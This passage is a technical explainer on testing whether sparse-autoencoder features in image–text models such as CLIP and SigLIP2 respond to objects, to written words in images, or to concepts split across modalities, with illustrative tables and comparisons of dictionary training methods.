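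| No dog, no writing | 5% | 5% |
| Dog, with the word "dog" | 90% | 92% |
| No dog, with the word "dog" | 6% | 92% |

The object effect is the difference a dog makes when there is no writing, which is 85 points for A and 1 for C. The word effect is the difference the word makes when there is no dog, which is 1 point for A and 87 for C. The rows with both a dog and a word show whether the two effects combine unexpectedly.

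It is best to use the same photos with and without the word, so that the background and lighting stay the same. There are several ways to add it, and each has a cost:

- Printing the word over the photo is easy, but it can cover part of the dog and rarely looks natural.
- Printing it in a strip beside the photo, as Liu and colleagues did, keeps the whole picture visible but shrinks it and adds a border.
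- An image-editing model can add a street sign or a neon sign that suits the scene, but it may misspell the word or change other parts of the picture.
- Photographing real objects with and without a written label avoids editing, but takes much longer. Materzyńska and colleagues collected 180 photos of 20 objects with misleading labels.

In the dictionary-free study, Liu and colleagues used an image-editing model to add words to photos in seven styles. The edits visibly changed 16.3 percent of the pixels on average, with a median of 11.5 percent. A feature that fires on the edited photo but not on the original may therefore be responding to the added sign rather than the word on it. The comparison should be between two edited photos with the same sign, one that says "dog" and one that says a different word.

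### Changing the word

Other words and strings show what exactly C responds to. The researcher can put each of these on the same 100 dog-free photos (the rates are again illustrative):

| Added to the photo | C fires on | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 92% | The original word |
| "hot dog" | 90% | The same spelling with another meaning |
| "puppy" | 8% | A related meaning with another spelling |
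| "perro" | 6% | The same meaning in Spanish |
| "собака" | 5% | The same meaning in another script |
| "dgo" | 12% | The same letters as a nonsense string |
| "table" | 5% | An unrelated word |
| "dog", blurred until illegible | 5% | A label with no readable letters |
| Blank label | 5% | The label itself |

C responds to the spelling d-o-g. A feature that also fired on "puppy" and "perro" would respond to what the writing means. That would be a more interesting result, but it still wouldn't show that the feature responds to dogs. A feature that fired equally on every row with legible letters would be a general detector of writing. Liu and colleagues' test with scrambled letters showed that the heads they studied were detectors of this kind.

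If the feature doesn't respond to an image of the word "perro" or "собака", the encoder may be unable to read the word. For a dual encoder, the researcher can check this by comparing whole vectors instead of one feature. If the image of the word "perro" isn't closer to the typed word "perro" than to other typed words, the test provides no evidence about C.

Changes in CLIP's final answer are a poor substitute for feature activations here. Noever and Noever wrote "beetle" on an apple, and CLIP answered "bee". "Beetle" wasn't among the possible answers, and "bee" was the one that shared its first three letters, so CLIP may have responded to the word's spelling rather than its meaning as an insect.

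Mismatched words are also useful on photos that do contain dogs. Suppose A fires on 90 percent of dog photos without writing, 81 percent with "cat" added, 82 percent with a nonsense string and 89 percent with a blank label. The meaning of "cat" can't be the main reason for the drop, because the nonsense string has almost the same effect. More likely, the letters activate other features, and because a TopK dictionary limits how many features can be active, these can push a weak dog feature out of the top k. Without the nonsense string, the researcher might have concluded that the written word "cat" suppresses the dog feature.

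### Covering the writing and locating the activation

The opposite approach is to start with natural photos that contain writing and cover it. Covering anything changes a photo, so the researcher should also cover an equally large area elsewhere. These are illustrative average activations on dog photos with the word "dog":

| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Writing covered | 1.4 | 0.1 |
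| Equal area elsewhere covered | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Covering the writing lowers C's activation by 1.8 more than covering another area does, a difference of 90 percent of C's original activation. For A, there is no difference. The control area should cover about as much of the dog as the writing does. If the word is on the dog's coat, covering it also hides part of the dog, which may be enough to lower A's activation. A grey rectangle may also activate some features itself. Filling the area with a plausible background looks more natural, but the software may add new letters, so it makes sense to run OCR again afterwards.

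In a multimodal language model, the researcher can also look at which image tokens a feature fires on. If the writing covers 5 percent of the tokens but has 80 percent of the feature's total activation, the feature is 16 times as active there as it would be if its activation were spread evenly. This is useful evidence, but patches exchange information as they pass through the encoder, so a feature's strongest token may be far from what caused it to fire. Kravets and colleagues found that in CLIP's image encoder, the peak is usually outside the relevant object. A feature that peaks on the background may therefore still depend on a word, which the researcher can test by covering the word.

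The final vector of a dual encoder has no positions, but researchers can trace a feature back to the patches with attributions like those in the nTAS. Attention weights alone are less reliable, because a head can attend to a patch without taking much of the feature from it. Attributions also vary between pictures, so averages over many photos are better evidence than a few striking heat maps. In Liu and colleagues' examples, one head's attribution covered the word "cauliflower" on a photo of a boar but missed the word "pot" on a photo of a melon. Liu and colleagues didn't test handwriting, extreme warping or very faint letters, so a low nTAS for printed words doesn't rule out the feature responding to these.

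### Features that respond to both

Some features respond both to dogs and to the written word "dog". This is unsurprising, since CLIP can match some photographs to images of their class names. These features link language with visual content, so they should not be discarded along with C, but a report should state that part of their response comes from writing.

The clearest way to do this is to give the average activation for all four combinations. Here are two illustrative features:

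| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dog nor word | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog only | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Word only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dog and word | 1.6 | 1.1 |

In the first feature, a dog adds 1.0 and the word adds 0.5, whether or not the other is present. The dog's share of the two effects is 1.0/1.5, or 67 percent. In the second feature, a dog adds 1.0 without the word and 0.5 with it, for an average of 0.75. The word adds 0.5 without a dog and nothing with one, for an average of 0.25, so the dog's share is 75 percent. A single percentage doesn't show whether each effect depends on the other, so the four averages should be reported with it.

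These shares describe a balanced set of photos. In everyday photos, how much writing contributes depends on how often the word appears. If 5 percent of dog photos contain the word "dog", the word adds an average of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the first feature's activation on dog photos, compared with 1.0 from the dogs. On photos of pet shops, writing might contribute much more.

The share of a feature's firings that occur on photos with the word can show the contribution of writing only when compared with the share of photos that contain the word. In the collection where 40 of 100 dog photos contain "dog", A fires equally often with and without the word, so 40 percent of its firings on dog photos are on those 40, even though the writing has no effect on it. For C, the figure is about 91 percent.

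For a whole dictionary, the researcher can use thresholds chosen in advance to group the features that passed the earlier tests. Suppose 200 features seemed to be shared between text and unfiltered photos, and the audit finds that in photos 150 respond only to the object, 30 to both the object and the written word, and 20 only to the written word. Then 180 of the 200, or 90 percent, link language with visual content, and the other 20 link text only with writing inside images. Features with too few suitable photos to test belong in a separate group.

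Some concepts are hard to test because the writing is part of the object. A stop sign normally has the word "stop" on it, and covering the word makes it a less typical stop sign. Stop signs in other languages help, as do photos of the word "stop" on objects that aren't signs. If the feature fires only when the red octagon and the word appear together, neither the object effect nor the word effect will be large, and only images with both will show what the feature responds to.

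## When one concept is split over two features

Feature D has failed every test so far, but its text counterpart in the same dictionary fires on sentences about dogs. Suppose D fires on 88 percent of the dog photos and 4 percent of the other photos, while its counterpart fires on 82 percent of the dog sentences and 5 percent of the others (illustrative numbers again). Together they have a selectivity of 0.84 on photos and 0.77 on sentences, about as good as feature A, but testing one feature at a time would never reveal this.

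Kaushik and colleagues call a dictionary split only if no image vector and text vector share an active feature, however the dictionary decomposes them. A single dog feature that fires on both images and text would break this rule, so real dictionaries are at most partly split, and it makes more sense to ask whether a particular concept is split.

They also prove that matching images and texts never force a dictionary to split. If a split dictionary of p features rebuilds n image–text pairs whose vectors have a positive similarity, then another dictionary exists in which every image shares an active feature with its text, and each input has one more active feature than before. This guarantee is limited because the new dictionary has p + n features, one extra for every pair. With a million pairs, it could be closer to a list of the pairs than to a list of concepts.

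### The bridge matrix

To find D's counterpart, a researcher has to compare features with one another. Papadimitriou and colleagues do this with a bridge matrix, a table with one row and one column for every feature. The entry in row i and column j is

Bᵢⱼ = E[z_image,i × z_text,j] × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The average runs over matching images and captions. The first factor is large if feature i tends to be active on an image when feature j is active on its caption. The second is the cosine between their decoder directions, assuming that these have length 1. In matrix notation, the whole table is

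B = E[z_image z_textᵀ] ⊙ (DDᵀ)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the matrix D holds the decoder directions in its rows (it has nothing to do with feature D). A shared feature like A has a large entry on the diagonal, where its own activations on images and captions meet and the cosine is 1. A split concept has its large entry off the diagonal.

Take 1,000 caption pairs, with a dog in 100 of the photographs and a mention of it in 60 of their captions. D has an activation of 2 on the 100 photographs, its counterpart has an activation of 2 on the 60 captions, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Now add two features that have nothing to do with dogs. An image marker has an activation of 3 on every image, and a text marker has an activation of 3 on every caption. These are the bridge scores, all illustrative:

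| On the image ↓ / on the caption → | D's text counterpart | Text marker |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 |
| **Image marker** | 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.018 | 9.00 × 0.1 = 0.900 |

The two markers have by far the highest score, although they carry no information about which caption belongs to which image. Ordinary features that fire often cause the same problem. For example, an image feature for people and a text feature for colours might each fire on half of the inputs, independently and with an activation of 2. If their cosine is 0.2, their bridge score is 0.25 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.20, which is also higher than the score for dogs.

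The reason is that the entries of the bridge matrix add up to the average dot product between a reconstructed image and its reconstructed caption (leaving out the decoder's constant vector). Each entry is the contribution of one pair of features to that similarity. The markers contribute 0.9, but they contribute as much to the similarity between an image and the wrong caption.

To correct for this, the researcher shuffles the captions, computes a second bridge matrix from the mismatched pairs, and subtracts it from the first. With shuffled captions, the average product for D and its counterpart is 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, so their bridge score falls from 0.144 to 0.014, a difference of 0.13. The difference is zero for the other three entries in the table, as it is for people and colours.

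Papadimitriou and colleagues built an interactive tool that draws lines between the features with the highest bridge scores. In CLIP, it links a text feature for bananas to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces. Other linked features concern umbrellas, skateboarding, wooden surfaces and black-and-white photographs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a high score joins two features with the same meaning. One example, labelled "cat sitting", has the caption "A dog sitting down on a chair staring", so the label may be too narrow.

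Bridge scores can be used to estimate how much of the similarity between images and captions depends on split pairs. Dhimoïla and colleagues divided the total score for pairs with at least one bimodal feature by the total for pairs of unimodal features. For SAEs without special training to align the modalities, this ratio ranged from 0.33 in a small CLIP model to 8.7 in a large OpenCLIP model, so pairs with a bimodal feature made up about 25 percent of the total in the first model and 90 percent in the second. But the calculation doesn't subtract the scores for shuffled captions, so markers may account for much of the unimodal share.

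Their deletion test doesn't have this problem. They removed all the unimodal features, then measured how often a model still matched images and captions correctly in batches of 256. In the same SAEs, accuracy fell by 0.22 for the small CLIP model and by at most 0.04 for the other five models. Split pairs may therefore matter a good deal in one model and very little in another.

A bridge score also combines how often two features fire together with the cosine between their directions, so it is better to report the two factors side by side. A score of 0.144 could come from two features that often fire together but have a cosine of 0.6, or from two features with the same direction that fire together less often.

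### Correlation and direction in two separate dictionaries

Lee and colleagues keep the two factors apart. They train one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then compute two numbers for every image feature i and text feature j:

correlation = Corr(z_image,i, z_text,j)

distance = 1 − cos(φ̂ᵢ, ψ̂ⱼ)

The correlation is computed over caption pairs and measures whether the features respond to related content. Unlike a bridge score, it doesn't grow just because two features are common. It is 0.76 for D and its counterpart in the example above, 0 for people and colours, and undefined for the two markers because they never vary. φ̂ᵢ and ψ̂ⱼ are the features' decoder directions, which estimate the model's own image direction φ and text direction ψ. A distance of 0 means the decoder directions are identical, and 1 means they are perpendicular.

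Each SAE in this study had 8,192 features, with 8 active at a time, so there were up to 67 million pairs to compare. If text and images used the same directions, the distances for highly correlated pairs should have been close to 0. In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, distances tended to be smaller at higher correlations, but even for correlations above 0.8 they clustered around a value well above 0. Larger versions of the four models gave the same result.

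The two baseball features, for example, have a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. Two features that respond to police officers have a distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees. The directions in each pair differ substantially, but they are much closer than chance would predict. In a space with 512 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09, while the baseball features have a cosine of 0.58.

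Some of the distance could come from randomness in SAE training. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 vectors with different random starting points, then matched their features as well as possible. The average cosine between matched features was 0.16 overall, but 0.92 for the 512 most energetic features. So two SAEs trained on the same data can give a rare concept quite different directions, but they usually give a common one similar directions. Baseball is common in COCO, so training noise probably doesn't explain a cosine of 0.58.

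A researcher could easily measure this noise by training two SAEs on images, correlating their features over the same images, and computing the distances between the matched directions. A distance of 0.42 between image and text is a real difference if highly correlated image features are typically 0.08 apart, but mostly noise if they are typically 0.35 apart. The same check matters for text, because one modality may be noisier.

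Rare features can reach a correlation of 1 by chance here too, and with 67 million pairs there are many chances for this to happen. Requiring a minimum number of firings removes most of these accidental matches, and computing the correlation on new caption pairs removes many of the rest. A strict correlation cutoff can also reject real matches. A cutoff of 0.8 would reject D and its counterpart, whose correlation is below 0.8 only because 40 captions don't mention the dog.

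A concept can also be split over more than two features. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 captioned images, one image feature fires on 50 close-ups of dogs, another on 50 dogs in the distance, and a single text feature on the captions of all 100. Each image feature has a correlation of about 0.69 with the text feature. Lee and colleagues match features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. It would match the text feature with one of the image features and leave the other with an unrelated partner. Listing every partner above a chosen correlation is a safer way to measure how a concept is represented.

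Since dogs and leashes also occur together, the matched concept set still has to confirm any partner that the correlation suggests for D.

### How the sparsity step can split a shared direction

TopK can set a feature's activation to zero in one modality even if the model uses a single direction for the concept. If it does this to one feature on text and to a similar feature on images, the two form a split pair.

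Suppose a dog adds the same vector v to images and text. Suppose also that every image vector contains an offset u and every text vector contains −u, with u and v perpendicular and both of length 1. The dictionary has two dog features:

- D has the direction 0.99v + 0.14u.
- Its counterpart has the direction 0.99v − 0.14u.

The cosine between these directions is 0.96, so they are almost the same. If each feature's score is the dot product between the input and its direction, the scores are:

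| | Dog photo | Dog sentence |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.99 + 0.14 = 1.13 | 0.99 − 0.14 = 0.85 |
| Text counterpart | 0.99 − 0.14 = 0.85 | 0.99 + 0.14 = 1.13 |
| Lowest score that survives TopK | 1.00 | 1.00 |

D fires only on the photo, and its counterpart fires only on the sentence. Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the SAE projection effect. If the lowest surviving score were 0.80, both features would fire on both inputs. The split can also happen when the scores are equal, if competition from other features is stronger in one modality.

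To see whether a feature's direction depends on modality, they use it as a modality classifier:

1. Take equal numbers of image vectors and text vectors.
2. Compute the dot product of each vector with the feature's decoder direction, ignoring TopK.
3. Find the cutoff that best separates the images from the texts.
4. Record the share of vectors on the correct side.

An accuracy of 1 means the direction separates the modalities perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, the average dot product with D's direction is 0.14 for photos without dogs and −0.14 for sentences without dogs. If other content makes individual dot products vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best cutoff is right about 61 percent of the time. D would therefore have a modality score near 1, but its direction would barely distinguish images from text. In the dictionaries of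 Papadimitriou and colleagues, such features were especially common for CLIP and AIMv2.

Random directions make a useful baseline for this test, because the modality gap is so wide that even a random direction will often separate images from text slightly. The encoder is also worth testing, because in most SAEs a feature's score comes from a separate set of encoder weights, which can favour images even if the decoder direction doesn't. In that case, the feature fires on one modality because its encoder detects the modality, and TopK has little effect.

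Dhimoïla and colleagues use the same classifier but judge the results differently. A unimodal feature's score is its accuracy, while a bimodal feature gets

1 − 2 × (max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy) − 0.5)

At an accuracy of 0.61, a unimodal feature would score 0.61 and a bimodal feature would score 0.78. The standard SAEs had energy-weighted average scores between 0.84 and 0.90 for each dictionary, so most of the energy was in features whose directions fit their firing patterns. This limits how much thresholding can explain, but only for the energetic features, because a few markers can dominate an energy-weighted average.

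### When the directions themselves differ

Lee and colleagues propose a different cause. If the model uses two directions for dogs, training an SAE only for good reconstruction encourages it to learn two features.

The argument starts with the case where concepts are so rare that inputs containing two of them hardly matter. A dog photo is then some amount of the image direction φ, and a dog sentence is some amount of the text direction ψ. If the dictionary has at least twice as many features as there are concepts, it can align one feature exactly with φ and another with ψ, and do the same for every other concept. Each feature then reconstructs its inputs perfectly, so no dictionary can do better.

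A single dog feature would have to lie between φ and ψ. If the cosine between them is ρ, the halfway direction misses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length in each modality. For a cosine of 0.58, like that of the baseball features, it misses 21 percent. The reconstruction loss has no term that favors one feature over two, so separate features give a lower loss whenever ρ is less than 1.

With a smaller dictionary, some directions have to share a feature, but they may not be the ones that represent the same concept. When two equally strong directions with cosine ρ share a feature, the combined loss is 1 − ρ. Suppose the directions for dog photos and dog sentences have a cosine of 0.6, while those for dog photos and wolf photos have a cosine of 0.8. Merging the two dog directions gives a loss of 0.4, and merging the two photo directions gives a loss of 0.2. The dictionary would therefore merge dog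 photos with wolf photos before it merged dog photos with dog sentences.

This result describes the best possible dictionary, which training doesn't always find. Lee and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data with 3,072 different directions and an SAE with 8,192 features. The SAE had room for every direction, but it still used a single feature for an image direction and a text direction when the two were close but not identical.

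The argument also depends on there being one active feature per concept. When several can be active, a dictionary could describe a dog photo as a shared dog feature plus an image-specific correction. For a cosine of 0.6, the two directions are

φ = 0.89s + 0.45r

ψ = 0.89s − 0.45r

where s is the halfway direction and r is perpendicular to it. Because activations can't be negative, this description needs three features (s, r and −r), with two active on each input. The split description needs two features, with one active. Both are exact, and the one with fewer active features has an advantage in a sparse dictionary. Dhimoïla and colleagues built artificial data on this principle, so that the same vectors had one description with shared features and another with separate ones. With 20 active features per vector in the split description, the shared description needs 39.

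The model's vectors for dogs in text and dogs in images can have a large common part and a small difference, even when the dictionary gives them separate features. The dictionary may have no way to show this using only a few features, so a split doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the two separately.

Lee and colleagues also argue that the modality gap implies that directions differ between modalities. If every concept had the same direction in both, an image and its caption would have identical vectors, and they don't. But this proof assumes that captions are complete. If a caption leaves out grass that appears in the image, the vectors will differ even if φ and ψ are identical for every concept. The proof also guarantees a difference for only one concept, which could be just an offset that marks an input as an image or a text. The measured distances are much better evidence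 that the directions differ.

They suggest that training a dual encoder may leave the directions apart because the pressure to align φ and ψ depends on how strongly a concept contributes to the similarity of matching pairs. If so, common concepts would be better aligned than rare ones. Testing this prediction requires correcting for training noise, because SAEs also estimate the directions of rare concepts less reliably.

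SAEs sometimes split a concept even when its image and text directions are the same. In one of the artificial data sets by Dhimoïla and colleagues, the two directions of each shared concept were nearly identical. A standard SAE still learned spurious unimodal features, and its activations had an average similarity of only 0.29 to the true ones, compared with 0.83 when the true directions differed. Lee and colleagues found the reverse in their artificial data, where an SAE trained on both modalities did well when the directions coincided. The two studies used different kinds of SAE. Every vector in the first study also contained a strong feature specific to its modality, much like the markers above, while the second study had no such constant signal. A modality gap may therefore be enough to make an SAE split a concept, but neither study isolates its effect.

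### Telling the two causes apart

The modality classifier alone can't answer the question, because it detects only differences along directions that separate images from text in general. If r in the equations above were perpendicular to the offset between images and text, both dog directions would be poor modality classifiers even though they are 53 degrees apart.

A better test measures how much a dog raises D's score in each modality, before TopK. In the thresholding example, the rise is 0.99 in both modalities, from 0.14 to 1.13 on photos and from −0.14 to 0.85 on sentences. If D instead lies exactly on an image direction that has a cosine of 0.6 with the text direction, an equally strong dog signal raises the score by 1.0 on photos but only 0.6 on sentences. Comparing dog inputs with other inputs of the same modality removes the constant offset, so this test works even when the modality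 gap is large.

These are the results to expect from each cause when it acts alone:

| Check | Thresholding | Different directions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between D and its counterpart | Close to that of matched features in two SAEs trained on the same modality | Clearly lower |
| D's direction as a modality classifier | Near chance | Near chance or accurate |
| Rise in D's score caused by a dog | About equal in both modalities | Smaller in text |
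| Distance between matched features of separate image and text SAEs | No more than training noise | More than training noise |

The separate SAEs in the last row are very useful here. Their image and text features never compete for a place in the same top k, so that competition can't produce the distances that Lee and colleagues measured.

It is also possible to estimate the directions without any SAE. The researcher subtracts the average vector of the other photos from that of the dog photos, does the same for sentences, and takes the cosine between the two differences. Sampling noise makes this cosine too low, and splitting the data in half shows by how much. Suppose that two estimates from separate halves of the photos have a cosine of 0.80, two from separate halves of the sentences have a cosine of 0.70, and a photo estimate and a sentence estimate from halves of the same size have a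 cosine of 0.45. The corrected value is

0.45 / √(0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.60

This would support the explanation that the directions differ, unless the dog photos were mostly outdoors and the other photos weren't. In that case, the image direction would also include grass and sky.

If the directions do differ, the researcher can check whether the modality offset accounts for the difference. This involves removing the component along the line between the average image and the average text from both directions, then recomputing the cosine. For D and its counterpart, a value near 1 would mean that they represent dogs identically and differ only in how much of the offset they contain. A value still near 0.6 would mean that the model represents dogs themselves somewhat differently in images and text.

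Both causes can also act together. Directions with a cosine of 0.9 can slightly favor learning two features over one when an SAE is trained, and TopK can then make each feature fire on only one modality.

### Whether a split pair counts as shared

The answer depends on which of the four claims is being tested. Together, D and its counterpart show that the dictionary detects the same concept in text and images, but they don't support the claim that one feature fires on both. If their directions are nearly identical, they also support the claim that the model uses one direction, and the split is an artefact of the dictionary. If the cosine between them is 0.6, that claim is false.

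The best argument for counting such a pair as shared is that the pair helps a dual encoder match images with text. If D activates at 2 on a photo and its counterpart activates at 2 on the caption, they add 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4 to the similarity of the reconstructions, compared with 4 for a single feature.

Lee and colleagues also show that correlated features correspond well enough to help match images with captions. They tried to find the right caption for each COCO image by comparing only the activations from their two SAEs. This worked for 0.0 percent of images when the features were in arbitrary order, and for 16.0 percent after they matched the features by correlation. They computed those correlations on CC3M, so the matches carried over to a different dataset.

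But correlation alone doesn't show that two features share a representation. Suppose one SAE comes from a model that has seen only images and another from a model that has seen only text. Both could have a baseball feature, and the two would be correlated over caption pairs because photographs of baseball tend to have captions about baseball, though the models would have no representation in common. Matching the features would even help to find captions, as it did in the COCO test, because that test doesn't involve comparing their directions. CLIP's baseball features, by contrast, have a cosine of 0.58 in a common space, which is much too high for two unrelated directions.

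A pair should therefore count as a shared concept only if both features are selective for that concept and their cosine is clearly higher than that of unrelated image and text features from the same dictionaries. Random directions may have lower cosines than real features do, which would make the baseline too low. Calling such a pair a shared feature is still misleading. It is better to describe it as "one concept, two related directions" and report the correlation and the cosine.

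Lee and colleagues studied only dual encoders, as did Dhimoïla and colleagues. Training a dual encoder directly rewards a high dot product between matching inputs. A multimodal language model has no such objective for its inner layers, so two directions with a cosine of 0.6 may be either more or less interchangeable there than in CLIP. The same measurements are possible with its pooled activations if images and captions go through the model separately and both sets of directions come from the same layer.

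Split pairs also lower the percentage of a dictionary's features that count as shared. Suppose a dictionary has 300 features that each respond to one concept in both modalities, and 200 more concepts that are each split over two features. Only 300 of the 700 features, or 43 percent, are shared. But the dictionary links text and images for all 500 concepts, using one feature for 60 percent of them and two for the rest.

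## How the choice of dictionary changes the verdict

Another dictionary for the same model might represent 100 of those 200 split concepts with one feature each. Then 400 of its 600 features, or 67 percent, would count as shared instead of 43 percent. The percentage depends on the dictionary's random initialization, training data, sparsity rule, and any loss term that rewards sharing.

### Random seeds and the data mix

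Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs for SigLIP2 that differed only in their random starting points. Common features were similar across the SAEs, but rare ones were not. The average cosine was 0.92 for the 512 most energetic features and 0.16 for all 4,096. If both averages come from the same matching, the other 3,584 features average only about 0.05, hardly better than unrelated directions. When the researchers varied the training data from five images per text to five texts per image, the common features were again stable and the rare ones changed a great deal.

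An unweighted percentage of shared features is therefore based mostly on features that another run wouldn't reproduce. The percentage may still be stable, just as two opinion polls can agree without asking the same people. If five runs give 29 to 32 percent (illustrative numbers), that supports a claim about the model and the training recipe, but not about any particular feature.

For a feature such as A, the researcher can look for its match in each of the other dictionaries by correlating activations over the same inputs, then repeat the selectivity test on each match. If three dictionaries have a shared dog feature and two split it into separate text and image features, the result to report is three out of five.

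The data mix can also change a feature in a predictable way. The reconstruction loss adds up the errors on all inputs, so with five images per text, errors on images count five times as much. Suppose one feature has to cover dogs in both modalities, and the model's two dog directions have a cosine of 0.6. These are the cosines between the best single direction and each of the two:

| Training data | With the image direction | With the text direction |
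|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Five images per text | 0.995 | 0.68 |
| Five texts per image | 0.68 | 0.995 |

If TopK keeps only activations that score at least 0.75, the first dictionary has a shared dog feature, the second has an image-only one, and the third has a text-only one. Averaging within each modality before computing the modality score won't correct this, because the imbalance is already in the feature's direction.

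### Dictionaries trained on text alone

The extreme case is a dictionary trained only on text. LLaVA and PaliGemma 2 each consist of an image encoder attached to an existing text model, so researchers can apply an SAE trained on that text model to image tokens. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was also trained only on text, yet its Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on photographs of the bridge.

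A dictionary trained only on text can't contain a feature learned from images alone. Suppose it has 10,000 features that fire on text, and 3,000 of them also fire on photographs. Then 30 percent of the features are bimodal, 70 percent are text-only and none are image-only. The zero results from the training data, so it isn't evidence that the model lacks image-only features. An SAE trained on both text and image tokens might find thousands of them in the same layer.

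The features that do fire on photographs may also fit them badly. A TopK dictionary keeps its k largest scores even if none of its directions describes the input well. Before interpreting any activations, the researcher should therefore measure how much of the variance in the image tokens the dictionary explains:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ has to be the average image token, not the average over all tokens. Suppose the mean squared distance of image tokens from their own average is 1, and the squared distance between that average and the average over all tokens is 9. If the reconstruction error is 0.8, the dictionary explains 1 − 0.8/10, or 92 percent, of the variance around the overall average, but only 1 − 0.8/1, or 20 percent, of the variance around the image average. Most of the 92 percent comes from identifying the token as an image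 token.

If an SAE of the same size trained on image tokens explains 80 percent of the variance in image-token activations and the text-trained dictionary explains 35 percent, the text-trained one misses a lot that a dictionary could have captured. The dictionary's fit on text tokens also needs checking, because training a model to handle images often changes its language layers, and an SAE trained on the original text model may no longer fit them well.

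Some results hold even when the dictionary reconstructs image tokens poorly. If a text-trained feature fires on 90 of 100 dog photos and 5 of 100 other photos, the model must represent something about dogs along that direction, however much the dictionary leaves out. But if the dictionary leaves out most of the variance in the image tokens, we can conclude very little from failing to find a dog feature or from the overall percentage of shared features.

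### Different rules for sparsity

TopK computes all the scores at once. Matching pursuit, the method that *From Flat to Hierarchical* brought to SAEs, picks features one at a time:

1. Find the feature whose direction best matches the input.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution.
3. Find the feature that best matches what remains, and repeat until k features are active.

Matching pursuit could help produce shared features because it removes each selected feature before choosing the next. Suppose a dog photo is v + 3u and a dog sentence is v − 3u, where v is the dog direction and u is the offset between modalities. If matching pursuit first removes 3u from the photo and −3u from the sentence, v remains in both, so the same dog feature fits both. With TopK, the offset is still present when the dog features are selected, so it can split the concept into separate features for photos and sentences.

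*From Flat to Hierarchical* did find a flatter distribution of modality scores with matching pursuit than with standard SAEs. But Dhimoïla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on CLIP and got a rather different picture. They computed the ratio of bridge scores from the previous section, which they call ρ. The table converts it into the share of the total that comes from pairs with a bimodal feature, with the explained variance in brackets:

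| Rule | 8 features per vector entry, 20 active | 64 features per vector entry, 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| Set negative scores to zero | 32% (0.69) | 63% (0.72) |
| Set scores below a learned threshold to zero | 49% (0.74) | 59% (0.81) |
| TopK | 66% (0.78) | 64% (0.84) |
| TopK across a batch | 49% (0.78) | 73% (0.84) |
| Matching pursuit | 25% (0.86) | 53% (0.93) |

The first two rules only approximate the target numbers of active features. The share for the same model ranges from 25 to 73 percent, depending on the dictionary. Matching pursuit has the lowest share in both columns, although it reconstructs the vectors best, so better reconstruction doesn't imply more sharing. The ranking of the other rules changes with the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. Since ρ isn't corrected for mismatched pairs, these shares are better for comparing dictionaries than for estimating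 how much alignment depends on shared features.

### The group-sparse loss

Kaushik and colleagues add a term to the loss that makes sharing cheaper. For an image with activations z₁, …, zₘ and its caption with activations w₁, …, wₘ, the term is

λ × (√(z₁² + w₁²) + √(z₂² + w₂²) + … + √(zₘ² + wₘ²))

where λ sets its weight. If one dog feature has an activation of 1 on both the image and the caption, it adds √2, or 1.41, to the sum. If D has an activation of 1 on the image and its text counterpart has an activation of 1 on the caption, they add 2.

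Their full method also hides a random selection of features at each training step, using the same selection for the image and its caption. Each feature is hidden with probability 0.2, so D is hidden while its counterpart remains available in 16 percent of steps (0.2 × 0.8). In those steps, the dictionary has to reconstruct dog photos without D, which pushes the counterpart to respond to photos as well.

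A third difference from an ordinary SAE is that the model learns separate constant vectors for images and text, which it subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. These constants can absorb the modality offset, so the dictionary needs no marker features for it. The standard SAE in the comparison has one constant for both, so some of the improvement may come from the extra constant rather than the new loss or the masking.

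The method increased the number of features that fire at least once in each modality on 10,000 held-out pairs. As a percentage of all the features that fire at all:

| Model, training data | Standard SAE | Group-sparse | Group-sparse with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 66 | 86 | 85 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | 46 | 66 | 67 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | 82 | 90 | 91 |

The denominator makes a big difference. In the standard SAE for AIMv2, 79 percent of the features never fired, so the 82 percent of live features is only 18 percent of the dictionary.

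To test whether the activations retain the model's alignment, Kaushik and colleagues used them for zero-shot classification. They compared each image's activations with those of a text for every class, and chose the class with the highest cosine similarity. In a completely split dictionary, every cosine would be zero. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model, test set | Standard SAE | Group-sparse with masking | Model's own vectors |
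|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 65.7 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 30.3 | 37.3 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP2, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 45.1 | 48.1 | 68.6 |
| AIMv2, ImageNet | 44.3 | 52.2 | 74.5 |

CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, such as cats and trucks, while ImageNet has 1,000. With CLIP, the new method recovers 71 percent of the accuracy that the standard SAE loses on CIFAR-10, but only 18 percent on ImageNet. The new method's dictionary apparently still omits or splits some of what CLIP uses to tell similar classes apart.

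The number of active features, k, also matters. In a separate set of CLIP dictionaries, all with 8,192 features, raising k from 16 to 64 increased ImageNet accuracy from 31.4 to 39.9 percent with the full method, but only from 27.6 to 30.4 percent with a standard SAE.

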